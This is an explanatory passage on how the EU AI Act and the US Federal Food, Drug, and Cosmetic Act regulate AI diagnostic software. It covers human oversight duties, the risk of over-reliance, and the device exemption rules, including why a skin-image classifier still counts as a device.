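As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act does not prescribe a deferral rule or a maximum rate of missed unfamiliar cases, and its warning about over-reliance does not cover the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues observed after a deferral.

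The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a skin-image classifier would count as a device even if a dermatologist reviewed every case.
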